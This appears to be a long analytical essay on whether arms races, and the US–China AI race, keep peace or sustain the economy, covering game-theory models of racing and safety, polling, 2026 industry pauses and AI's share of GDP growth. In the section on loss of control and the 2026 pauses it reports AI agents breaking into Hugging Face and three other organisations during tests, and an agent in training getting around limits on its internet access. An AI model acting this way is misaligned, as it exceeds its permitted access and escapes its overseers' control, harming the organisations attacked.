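Rivals can have reason to limit missile defences, even though defences don't kill anyone. A country that could shoot down most of the missiles fired at it might hope to attack first and survive the retaliation. Its rival would then have to build more missiles to be sure that enough got through.

In 1986 the United States and the Soviet Union had about 63,000 nuclear warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that by 2025 the United States and Russia had about 8,000 in their military stockpiles. Treaties account for only part of this decline. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw or destroy thousands of short-range weapons without signing anything. The two countries did not go to war with each other during the decline.

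The United States and Russia had relatively little to fight about in the 1990s, when Russia was weak and its relations with the West were friendly. That became much less true after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and it was clearly false after Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. The United States then sent Ukraine large amounts of weapons but no troops to fight, and Russia avoided attacking the NATO countries through which the weapons passed. Fear of nuclear war seems to have restrained both governments, although they had far fewer warheads than in 1986.

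Another reply is that Ronald Reagan's military build-up in the 1980s forced the Soviet Union to negotiate. Historians disagree about this, and many give more weight to Gorbachev's own aims and the troubles of the Soviet economy. But if the build-up did have this effect, it helped to end the arms race. That would make it a useful policy for a few years, but it wouldn't show that peace required the race to continue.

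The test is imperfect because competition never stopped completely. Both countries kept replacing old missiles, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin announced several new types of nuclear weapon, which he presented as an answer to American missile defences. Huntington might have said that a qualitative race continued while the numbers fell. The cuts also don't show what would happen in a world without nuclear weapons, since 8,000 warheads are still enough to destroy both countries.

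China is a better case of deterrence without a race. It first tested a nuclear bomb in 1964 and for decades kept no more than a few hundred warheads, while the superpowers had tens of thousands. Nobody attacked it with nuclear weapons or tried to invade it. But in 1969, after border clashes between the two countries, Soviet officials hinted that they might bomb China's nuclear sites, which were then few and vulnerable. A small arsenal can deter, but probably only once enough of it can survive an attack to retaliate.

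China has been building warheads much faster, going from perhaps 300 in 2020 to about 600 in 2025. New START expired in February 2026 with no treaty ready to replace it, three years after Russia suspended its participation. Russia and the United States both have stored warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, so their deployed arsenals could grow again fairly quickly. There was no war between the two countries during the forty years in which their arsenals shrank. If the arsenals grow and there is still no war, some people will probably credit the new race with keeping the peace, but they would have to account for that earlier period.

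## Rivalry in AI: security and social cohesion

Leading politicians in both American parties describe AI as a race with China that the United States has to win. Donald Trump's government called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", and Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, has warned that a country that falls behind in AI will fall behind in everything else. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes these statements and argues that the metaphor is wrong and dangerous. If there is such a race, it might stop one country from dominating the others and give a divided public a common purpose, as people have claimed older arms races did.

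### Is the AI race an arms race?

Most AI has no military use, so a race to build it may not be an arms race. The defence analyst Paul Scharre made this objection in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that countries gain most from such technologies by using them throughout the economy. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by only 7 percent in Russia, which didn't. A country that uses AI well in its factories and hospitals may likewise become stronger without racing to build AI weapons. Pascal and Hwang had already argued in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (2019) that mixing competition and cooperation with China would serve the United States better than an arms race.

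Scharre also looked at spending, using Wallace's definition of an arms race as a rivalry in which military budgets grow by more than 10 percent a year instead of the usual 4 or 5 percent. In 2020 the United States spent about $5 billion on military AI research, or 0.7 percent of its defence budget. Doubling that sum in a year would have raised the whole budget by less than 1 percent. Rodriguez, a podcast host, summarises a later interview in which Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition" that favours the armed forces that learn to use AI best.

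Wallace's test would miss arms races in which new weapons replace old ones at no extra cost, as the *Dreadnought* did. AI could replace older weapons in the same way.

The spending figures are also out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for a group that develops drones and other autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The group had received $225.9 million the year before. The request for the whole department was $1.5 trillion, up 42 percent, so the group would get about 3.6 percent of it. DefenseScoop (2026) describes a request of about the same size that covers drone platforms and logistics as well as autonomy, so much of the money would not go to AI. Most of it also depends on a special budget bill (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone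 plan under DAWG*, 2026), which Congress may not pass. China's published defence budget grew by a little over 7 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold for a race.

An arms race seems to be only a minor part of the AI race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Scholars tended to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, but agreed that the competition could include an arms race in military applications. Kempkey and colleagues think this narrower race is already visible, because armies test AI-enabled weapons in regional wars and share the results with their allies.

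Competition between AI companies is less like an arms race than competition between countries is. According to CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, the leading firms want profits, and the best measures of their success are revenue and market share. But rivalry between companies and rivalry between countries affect each other. In 2025, technology lobbyists argued that Congress should stop US states from regulating AI for ten years because rules would help China. An arms industry benefits from fear of a foreign enemy in a similar way. The lobbyists might be right about China, but they would have reason to make this argument even if it were false.

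Most of the security argument is about a race to build either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match capable people at nearly all mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Neither clearly exists yet. A government can want a general lead in technology without racing for either.

### How AI rivalry might keep the peace

One argument for rivalry in AI is that it promotes stability by preventing a monopoly. If one country built an AI system that could find every enemy submarine, design weapons nobody else understood and break into any computer, it might be able to disarm its rivals and rule them. Writers on the subject call this a decisive advantage. If a second country had similar systems, neither could dominate the other, and smaller countries could play the two off against each other.

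Some defenders of racing want a monopoly, at least for a while. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should reach superintelligence first, use part of its lead to make the technology safe, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. This is an argument for winning a race and ending it, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that countries need a permanent rival.

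In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to prevent a monopoly on superintelligence without a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang then ran the AI company Scale. They called their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country seemed close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would dominate them or lose control of the system. They could then sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing the data centres. Since every government would expect this response, none would try to gain a monopoly.

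This is a case for deterrence. To threaten a rival's AI project, a country must be able to find and damage it, but doesn't need better AI than the rival. A country whose systems are half as good can still cut the power to its rival's data centres, and doubling the quality of its own systems may not make the attack much easier. Because each side slows the other down, *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) does not count this approach as racing. The proposal is more like two countries keeping fixed nuclear arsenals than two countries expanding them.

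A critic could reply that sabotage would soon require good AI too. A large project might use thousands of AI systems to find and repair weaknesses in its own software, and an attacker would need equally good systems to get in. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want the United States to compete with China in AI, as a separate part of their strategy. But a contest between cyberattack and cyber defence would be much narrower than a race to superintelligence, and a country could keep up in that contest without joining the race.

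Deterrence of this kind may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that chips and algorithms keep improving, so a country could eventually make progress without a huge data centre that its enemies can see. If cyberattacks stopped working, the only threat left would be missiles, and a government might fire them at a data centre because of a mistaken report. The threat also has to be credible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, although they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

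### Racing and safety

Preventing a monopoly would not be worthwhile if the rivals built something neither could control. "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this danger as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much effort to put into safety, from 0 to 1, and its speed is its capability minus its safety effort. The fastest team wins. If the winner's safety effort is s, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

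A team gets 1 if it wins with a safe AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capability. Let team A lead team B by D, and suppose A chooses a safety effort of s. B can win only if it cuts its own safety effort to just below s − D, so winning is worth about s − D to B. If B lets A win, it gets (1 − e)s. B will therefore try to overtake A when

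s − D > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > D/e.

To stay ahead, A has to reduce its safety effort to D/e, where D is its lead and e is the level of enmity. If D/e is 1 or more, A can be as careful as it likes. The table shows the chance of a disaster, 1 − D/e, for different values of D and e.

| A's lead | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
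| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

If A had no rival, it would choose full safety and the chance of a disaster would be zero. The model therefore weakens the argument for a balance of power. Although two closely matched rivals are the least able to dominate each other, they are also the most tempted to skimp on safety.

The table could lend Aschenbrenner some support, because a country with a long lead has time to be careful, but leads in AI have been hard to keep. Arbel and Tokson describe how OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. OpenAI had kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked and so gave them a direction for their own research. The AI company Anthropic has also accused three Chinese developers of using about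 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. If a company's progress helps its rivals catch up, developing AI faster may not increase D by much.

The model's percentages are illustrative, since nobody can measure e. The model leaves out agreements and customers who avoid dangerous products, and it assumes that enough effort can make a team's AI completely safe. In the full model, risk increases with the number of teams and, more surprisingly, with how much they know about each other's capabilities.

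Some evidence suggests that developers behave like this. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, which is close to what the model predicts. Deadlines can have the same effect without a rival. Scharre describes how the US programme developing the V-22 aircraft, under pressure to stay on schedule, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. The problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

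### Would a country be wise to race?

Each country might accept these risks if the alternative were domination by the other. This argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants these assumptions but argues that they make racing a bad idea.

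If superintelligence could destroy China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, the Chinese government would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman think that the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways:

- **China might not understand what superintelligence could do.** But then China wouldn't be racing to build it, and the United States would have no need to race either.
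- **The United States might keep the project secret.** But the project would need enormous amounts of electricity and large numbers of chips and researchers, which are hard to hide.
- **China might expect to win.** But then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

Espionage makes the problem worse. If China can steal American AI work, it keeps up and the United States gains little by racing, but if it can't, an attack becomes more attractive.

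The same assumptions also make losing control more dangerous. A system that can defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat the army of the country that built it. AI would probably have to improve extremely quickly to give one country such a lead, and researchers would have little time to find out whether their methods of control still worked. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have great power over their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy rather than protect it as intended.

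This argument works only against people who expect a decisive advantage. It has little force against ordinary competition for better chips and software, which Katzke and Futerman treat separately. They also describe a case in which a government would choose to go ahead. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it otherwise, with equally bad results. Going ahead then looks safer. But this calculation treats China's decision as fixed. If American restraint and inspections could lower the chance of a Chinese project from 20 to 5 percent, holding back would be safer.

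The table presents the disagreement as payoffs, giving the value of each outcome to one country, A, under three accounts. The numbers mainly rank the outcomes within each account, so they can't be compared across columns.

| Outcome | The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own view | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 10 |
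| Only A races | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first column of numbers is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change two of the numbers. They lower the value of a race between both countries from 2 to 1 because racing increases several risks, including war, misuse and loss of control. Much safety research also consists of tests that detect whether a system is dangerous, and these are of little use to a developer who can't stop without falling behind. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next.

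The paper lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage may be hard to get. A country's AI might have to be many generations ahead of its rival's, and the rival can steal or sabotage the technology before then.

These changes don't achieve as much as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest. In their version, if B holds back, racing and holding back are equally good for A, but if B races, racing is better. So A should race if there is any chance that B will. They reply that A can influence B's choice, and that cooperation has further benefits. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, A would do better by holding back whenever it thought B more likely than not to do the same.

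Under Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back if the other does. If country B holds back with probability p, restraint is worth 10p to country A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is greater than one ninth, so A needs very little trust in B. This result depends on valuing mutual restraint at 10. If it were worth 3, p would have to be greater than one half.

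None of these payoffs comes from data, but they show that whether a country should race depends on how much worse a race is than mutual restraint and on what the other country is likely to do.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing for superintelligence. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, and they cite research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that people connected with the United States had constructed almost all of the story of such a race. The American government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell some of its advanced chips to China. The evidence about China isn't conclusive, because outsiders can't see its government's private plans. But if China isn't yet racing, American talk of a race could start one through the security dilemma, as Arbel and Tokson also argue.

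Rendall and colleagues suggest that a country could share methods of controlling advanced AI without trusting its rival. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since both countries were safer if neither lost control of a bomb. A country that learned how to keep advanced AI under control would have a similar reason to share what it knew. Doing so may be difficult, though. Hatz describes work by Jeffrey Ding which found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required a good deal of trust, because each side risked giving away sensitive information.

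### Three premises in dispute

People who favour racing, deterrence or restraint disagree mainly about whether superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, how much of each other's work rivals can see, and how likely developers are to lose control.

| Premise | For racing | For deterrence by sabotage | Against racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | Whoever is first can dominate the rest | Fear of this makes threats of sabotage credible | It needs a lead that is hard to keep, and the prospect of it invites attack |
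| Observability | The leader can protect its work from spies and saboteurs | Rivals can find a dangerous project in time to stop it | Inspectors can tell whether countries are keeping an agreement |
| Loss of control | The risk is acceptable, or a lead leaves time to reduce it | The risk is a further reason to stop a rival | Racing makes the risk much worse |

The record so far supports sceptics of decisive advantage. Companies have repeatedly caught up with each other within months. Chinese nuclear forces don't depend much on computer networks, according to Arbel and Tokson, so even a brilliant hacker might not be able to disable them. James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countries could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But all this evidence comes from a period when people still did most AI research. If AI systems began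 to improve themselves quickly, a small lead might grow into a large one before anyone could catch up.

Whether governments could observe a rival's superintelligence project is harder to judge. Katzke and Futerman expect such a project to look quite different from civilian AI, which would make an agreement easy to check. That difference seems doubtful, because the most capable systems so far have come from companies that also sell chatbots, and the same data centres can serve both purposes. AI systems are also harder to count than missiles. However, sabotage has the same problem, since a government that can't see a project well enough to verify a treaty probably can't see it well enough to know when to attack.

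Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result about information suggests that two countries racing without an agreement may both become more reckless if they can see exactly how close the other is. But if they do have an agreement, each needs to see what the other is doing to trust it. Openness may therefore help only if it comes with a commitment to hold back.

On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that AI systems would seek power by 2043. Such surveys record opinions about something nobody has seen, but there is now better evidence about existing systems. In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported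 in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. This makes it harder to argue that developers already know how to keep their systems within limits and can safely go faster, though it doesn't show that a superintelligence would seize power.

### Has the race united the public?

If competition with China were uniting Americans, one would expect them to agree on the need to win and to trust each other and their government more. Polls show some agreement on the need to win. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, about four-fifths of Americans said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

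But in the same survey 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and only 9 percent wanted to develop AI as fast as possible. Large majorities of both parties favoured the rules. Most Americans seem to want their country to lead in AI but not to believe that the competition justifies greater risks.

Americans of both parties are also worried about the technology. The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. The figures for Republicans and Democrats were almost identical. But 54 percent of Republicans trusted the government to regulate AI well, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. A Republican was president at the time, which probably explains part of the gap.

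AI is therefore one of the few subjects on which ordinary Republicans and Democrats feel much the same. But they share unease about a technology that American companies are building, which is very different from uniting against a foreign enemy. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who called China an enemy fell from 42 percent in 2024 to 33 percent in 2025, while politicians were talking more about the AI race.

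Data centres are a practical test of whether people will make sacrifices for the race. They use land, water and a lot of electricity, and their owners often present them as necessary for beating China. In a 2025 poll by Heatmap, an energy news site, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre near their home and 42 percent said they would oppose one. Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of projects that residents had delayed or blocked between May 2024 and March 2025. Politicians from both parties spoke out against the projects, slightly more of them Republicans than Democrats.

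Congress gave a clearer answer in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of the proposal to stop states from regulating AI. The proposal's supporters had run advertisements saying that the United States couldn't let China get the upper hand. Some senators objected for reasons unrelated to China, such as protecting their states' own laws, but the appeal to a common enemy clearly didn't outweigh those reasons.

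The race may have had so little effect on social cohesion because it doesn't meet Coser's condition that people see a threat as aimed at all of them. Few Americans can point to anything Chinese AI has done to them, but many can point to a higher electricity bill or a job they expect to lose. The costs fall on particular towns and occupations, while the profits go to a few companies.

Trust in the federal government shows no sign that the AI race has increased cohesion. Pew found that 22 percent of Americans trusted it to do what is right always or most of the time in spring 2024, and 17 percent in September 2025, one of the lowest figures since pollsters began asking in 1958. Many other things affected trust in those years, so the race may have prevented a larger fall, but this is unlikely because in experiments by Myrick and by Yeung and Xu, reading about the Chinese threat did not make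 Americans warmer towards the other party. There is also little sign that the race has divided Americans by party. Their disagreements about data centres are mostly within parties and between neighbours.

In a survey that Stanford University's *AI Index* reported in 2025, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Rivalry with the United States could be part of the reason, but rapid economic growth or good experiences with technology may be a better explanation, because Indonesians were almost as positive and Indonesia isn't in the race.

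### Pauses and diplomacy in 2026

If AI companies or countries needed the race, slowing down should cause trouble. Several companies slowed down in 2026, mainly because they had lost control of their systems. In August OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post "Path to Astra". Anthropic's AI models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and at the end of August the company said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

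On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it moves, and that governments cooperate across borders. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", also appealed for restraint. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei, and Elon Musk, who owns a rival company, wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

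These endorsements can't show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, because in both games everyone prefers mutual restraint to a race. The games differ in whether a company would still hold back once it knew the others had. Anthropic and OpenAI each promised only to admit outside evaluators, which may make their work safer but doesn't oblige them to slow down.

OpenAI went further later in September, after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tools, along with similar testing and use, until it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved a model planned for release in October. Its competitors went ahead with new models. Anthropic released one on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's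 essay, and Google announced one on 30 September, though it restricted access at first.

Governments did less. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis, which reduced the danger of misunderstanding but didn't limit either side's weapons.

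By early October none of this had led to obvious disorder. OpenAI was still in business, no rival had gained a decisive advantage, and two governments that supposedly had to race had agreed to talk. This is weak evidence against the idea that even a brief pause by AI developers would have serious consequences.

These pauses provide very little evidence about whether companies or countries could do without the race. Two weeks is too short for a rival to gain a large lead from someone else's pause, and the consequences of OpenAI's longer pause may not appear for months. The companies stopped only some kinds of work and kept selling their existing models, and no government stopped anything. A pause by one company while its competitors carry on also tests only one-sided restraint. A proper test, which nobody has tried, would require the leading developers in both the United States and China to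 slow down for a year or more, with inspectors who could confirm that they had.

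## AI investment and the economy

In May 2026 David Sacks, who had stepped down as Donald Trump's AI adviser in March, wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He said AI had accounted for 75 percent of economic growth in the first quarter of 2026. *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) reached almost the same figure from official data.

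This resembles the military Keynesian argument, with data centres in place of battleships. To show that the economy needs an AI race, someone would have to establish four things:

1. AI spending produces most of the growth in the American economy.
2. Companies would stop spending if AI stopped improving.
3. AI will keep improving only if companies or countries race.
4. No other spending could take the place of AI spending.

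Sacks stated the first of these and implied the second. He also referred to stopping AI progress, but most people who want restraint propose slowing it down.

### How much growth comes from AI

Bove calculated that investment in computers and similar equipment, software, and research and development contributed 1.52 percentage points of the first quarter's 2 percent growth, or 76 percent of it. In the same data, consumer spending contributed 1.08 points, or 54 percent. The two shares add up to 130 percent because other items, including imports, reduced the total. The 76 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the economy produced only 24 percent of the growth.

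Imports matter so much because the United States buys most of its AI chips and servers from abroad. Suppose a company building a data centre spends $30 million on American builders and suppliers and $70 million on servers from Taiwan. Statisticians calculate GDP from spending, so they count the full $100 million as investment and then subtract the $70 million of imports, which leaves a $30 million rise in GDP. Crediting AI with adding the full $100 million to GDP would count Taiwanese output as American.

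Buying a foreign server neither raises nor lowers American GDP, because statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import. The exception is when the government records the import and the investment in different quarters. Zahn's *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated* makes the opposite mistake when it says that AI probably pushed GDP down in the initial estimate because technology firms imported so many chips.

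Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), three economists on the Federal Reserve's staff, estimated AI's contribution to GDP growth in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They added up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and their parts. According to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, their estimate for the first quarter of 2026 was 0.73 percentage points of 2.1 percent growth, or about 35 percent of the total. Without the subtraction, it would have been 1.18 points, or 56 percent. For the last quarter of 2025, subtracting imports reduced the estimate from 0.75 points to 0.14.

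Economists' estimates of how much AI investment contributes to American growth differ widely. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro 2026), published by the St. Louis Fed, compared the AI boom with the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and put AI's share of growth at 39 percent. Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs's chief economist, said that AI investment had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025 because so much of the equipment was imported.

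| Estimate | Period | What it counts | AI's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information-processing equipment and software | 92% |
| Rubinton and Patro | 2025, with data up to the third quarter | Hardware, software, research and data centres | 39% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | AI investment after subtracting imports | "Basically zero" |
| Bove | First quarter of 2026 | Information-processing equipment, software and research | 76% |
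| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Software, data centres, power facilities and computers, after subtracting net imports of computers | 35% |

Economists disagree partly because they count different things and don't all subtract imports. They also express AI's contribution as a share of total growth, which varies from quarter to quarter. If AI adds 1.5 points to growth, that is 94 percent of growth when the economy grows by 1.6 percent, 75 percent when it grows by 2 percent, and 35 percent when it grows by 4.3 percent. So AI can seem indispensable in a weak quarter and much less important in a strong one, even if AI spending hasn't changed.

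The Federal Reserve staff's estimate is probably the best of these, but still rough. The national accounts have no entry for AI, so Soto and colleagues used categories that include ordinary office computers and power lines for factories. They left out communications equipment, although data centres use a lot of it. Companies' own figures are no clearer. Amazon spends more on buildings and equipment than any other technology company, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of these assets at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was for warehouses and delivery.

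A share of growth is also very different from a share of GDP. Suppose an economy has an output of 100, including 4 of AI investment, and imports none of the equipment. A year later AI investment has risen to 5.5 and everything else has risen from 96 to 96.5, so output is 102. AI investment accounts for 75 percent of the growth but only 5.4 percent of the output. The table shows what would happen in the following year if everything else grew by another 0.5.

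| AI investment in the following year | Output | Change from 102 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by another 1.5, to 7 | 104 | +2.0% |
| Stays at 5.5 | 102.5 | +0.5% |
| Falls back to 4 | 101 | −1.0% |
| Disappears | 97 | −4.9% |

If AI investment stopped rising, three-quarters of the growth would disappear, but the economy would still grow slightly. If investment fell back to its old level, there would be a recession, and if it ended completely, the recession would be severe. None of these outcomes is close to halting the economy, and imports make the real effects smaller. The table assumes that other spending would stay the same, but it might rise or fall.

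### Share prices and household spending

If AI shares fell, other spending might fall too, because AI has made many Americans richer on paper. People whose shares have gone up tend to save less and buy more, so a boom in AI shares can support businesses unrelated to AI, such as restaurants and car dealers. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate, while total wages had risen by only 0.6 percent after inflation over the previous year. Its explanation is that richer households were spending their gains from shares. This seems plausible, but the article doesn't measure the effect, and it reports that people were also drawing on their savings.

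"Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy" (2021), by Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek, compares American counties by how much stock their residents own. It finds that when share prices rose, employment and wages increased more in counties where people owned more stock, especially in local businesses such as restaurants. It estimates that people spend an extra 3.2 cents a year for every extra dollar of stock wealth.

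On 5 November 2026, the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large and mostly technology firms, were on course to lose more than $2 trillion of their value in a day, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). If Americans cut their spending by 3.2 cents for each dollar of stock wealth lost, a $2 trillion fall would reduce spending by $64 billion over a year, or about 0.2 percent of GDP. The actual reduction would be smaller because foreigners own some of the shares.

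A much larger crash could cause a recession. In October 2025 Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated in *The Economist* that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion. She thought it would lower GDP growth by about two percentage points, not counting any fall in investment. The estimate of 3.2 cents per dollar gives a similar result of $640 billion in lost spending, or about 2 percent of GDP. In January 2026 the Fund estimated that a milder shock, in which AI shares fell moderately and borrowing became harder, would lower global growth by about 0.4 points.

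These scenarios are good reasons to fear a crash, but they do not show that the economy needs a race. Share prices depend on the profits that investors expect, and a race can raise those expectations too far or push companies into spending more than they will earn back. A crash could therefore come during the race. The scenarios also include little about how far the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, could limit the damage.

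### What AI investment displaces

A fall in AI investment might also help other parts of the economy, because AI companies compete with everyone else for workers, materials, electricity and loans. The National Memo reports that businesses in several regions can't find construction workers, and that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Computer prices, which had been falling for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. After inflation, spending on most other kinds of equipment has barely risen in two years.

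Housing may have suffered too. Mortgage rates rose by more than a percentage point in a year, and housing construction fell in six of the seven quarters up to September 2026. According to the article, most people blame AI borrowing for the bulk of a similar rise in the interest rate on ten-year government bonds, but this is uncertain because investors may simply have expected the Federal Reserve to keep rates high. Deportations have also reduced the number of construction workers. So AI probably isn't responsible for all of the weakness elsewhere in the economy.

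To the extent that AI is responsible for growth, estimates of its contribution are too high even after economists subtract imports. If the electricians building data centres would otherwise have built houses, the gain is only the difference in value between the two. Furman made this point about his own figure of 92 percent. He thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have increased growth in other sectors, perhaps making up for about half of what AI had added. Barro and Redlick found that military spending similarly reduced private investment.

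### The fall in AI shares

American technology shares reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell for most of two months. The fall became much steeper after the elections of 3 November. The Democrats made large gains, and investors expected them to regulate AI more strictly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* that voters also backed limits on data centres and that the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, fell by 4.4 percent. The chipmaker Nvidia lost 9 percent on 5 November. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk around 30 percent of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States in 2028.

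By late November investors were at least as worried about debt. Companies had borrowed heavily to build data centres, and interest rates were rising. The government was paying 4.82 percent on ten-year bonds on 25 November, even after the rate fell that day. In The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), the MUFG analyst Derek Halpenny calls higher interest rates the "real issue", because they make investors doubt that AI companies can keep paying for their expansion.

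The doubts were greatest about companies such as CoreWeave, which borrow money to build data centres and then rent out the computing power. According to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026), CoreWeave's bonds fell until they yielded almost 18 percent a year, a sign that investors saw a serious risk of default. The cost of insuring the debt of Alphabet, Google's owner, also reached a record, even though the company is one of the most profitable in the world. Shares in Anthropic, which had gone on sale at $83 the week before, fell to $73.85. At its lowest point that day, the Nasdaq 100 was 20 percent below its October record.

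AI wasn't the only cause of the market's fall. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned and then returned, and on 25 November the Trump administration proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners. The market also recovered quickly. By 1 December, Anthropic's shares were at $110.76 and the S&P 500 was up about 8 percent for the year, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). Nvidia's shares were still about 34 percent below their October record.

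Shareholders lost a lot of money in the falls, but a lower share price doesn't by itself destroy a factory or a job. It harms the wider economy only if people spend less, companies find it harder to raise money, or borrowers default and damage their lenders.

### What the economic data show

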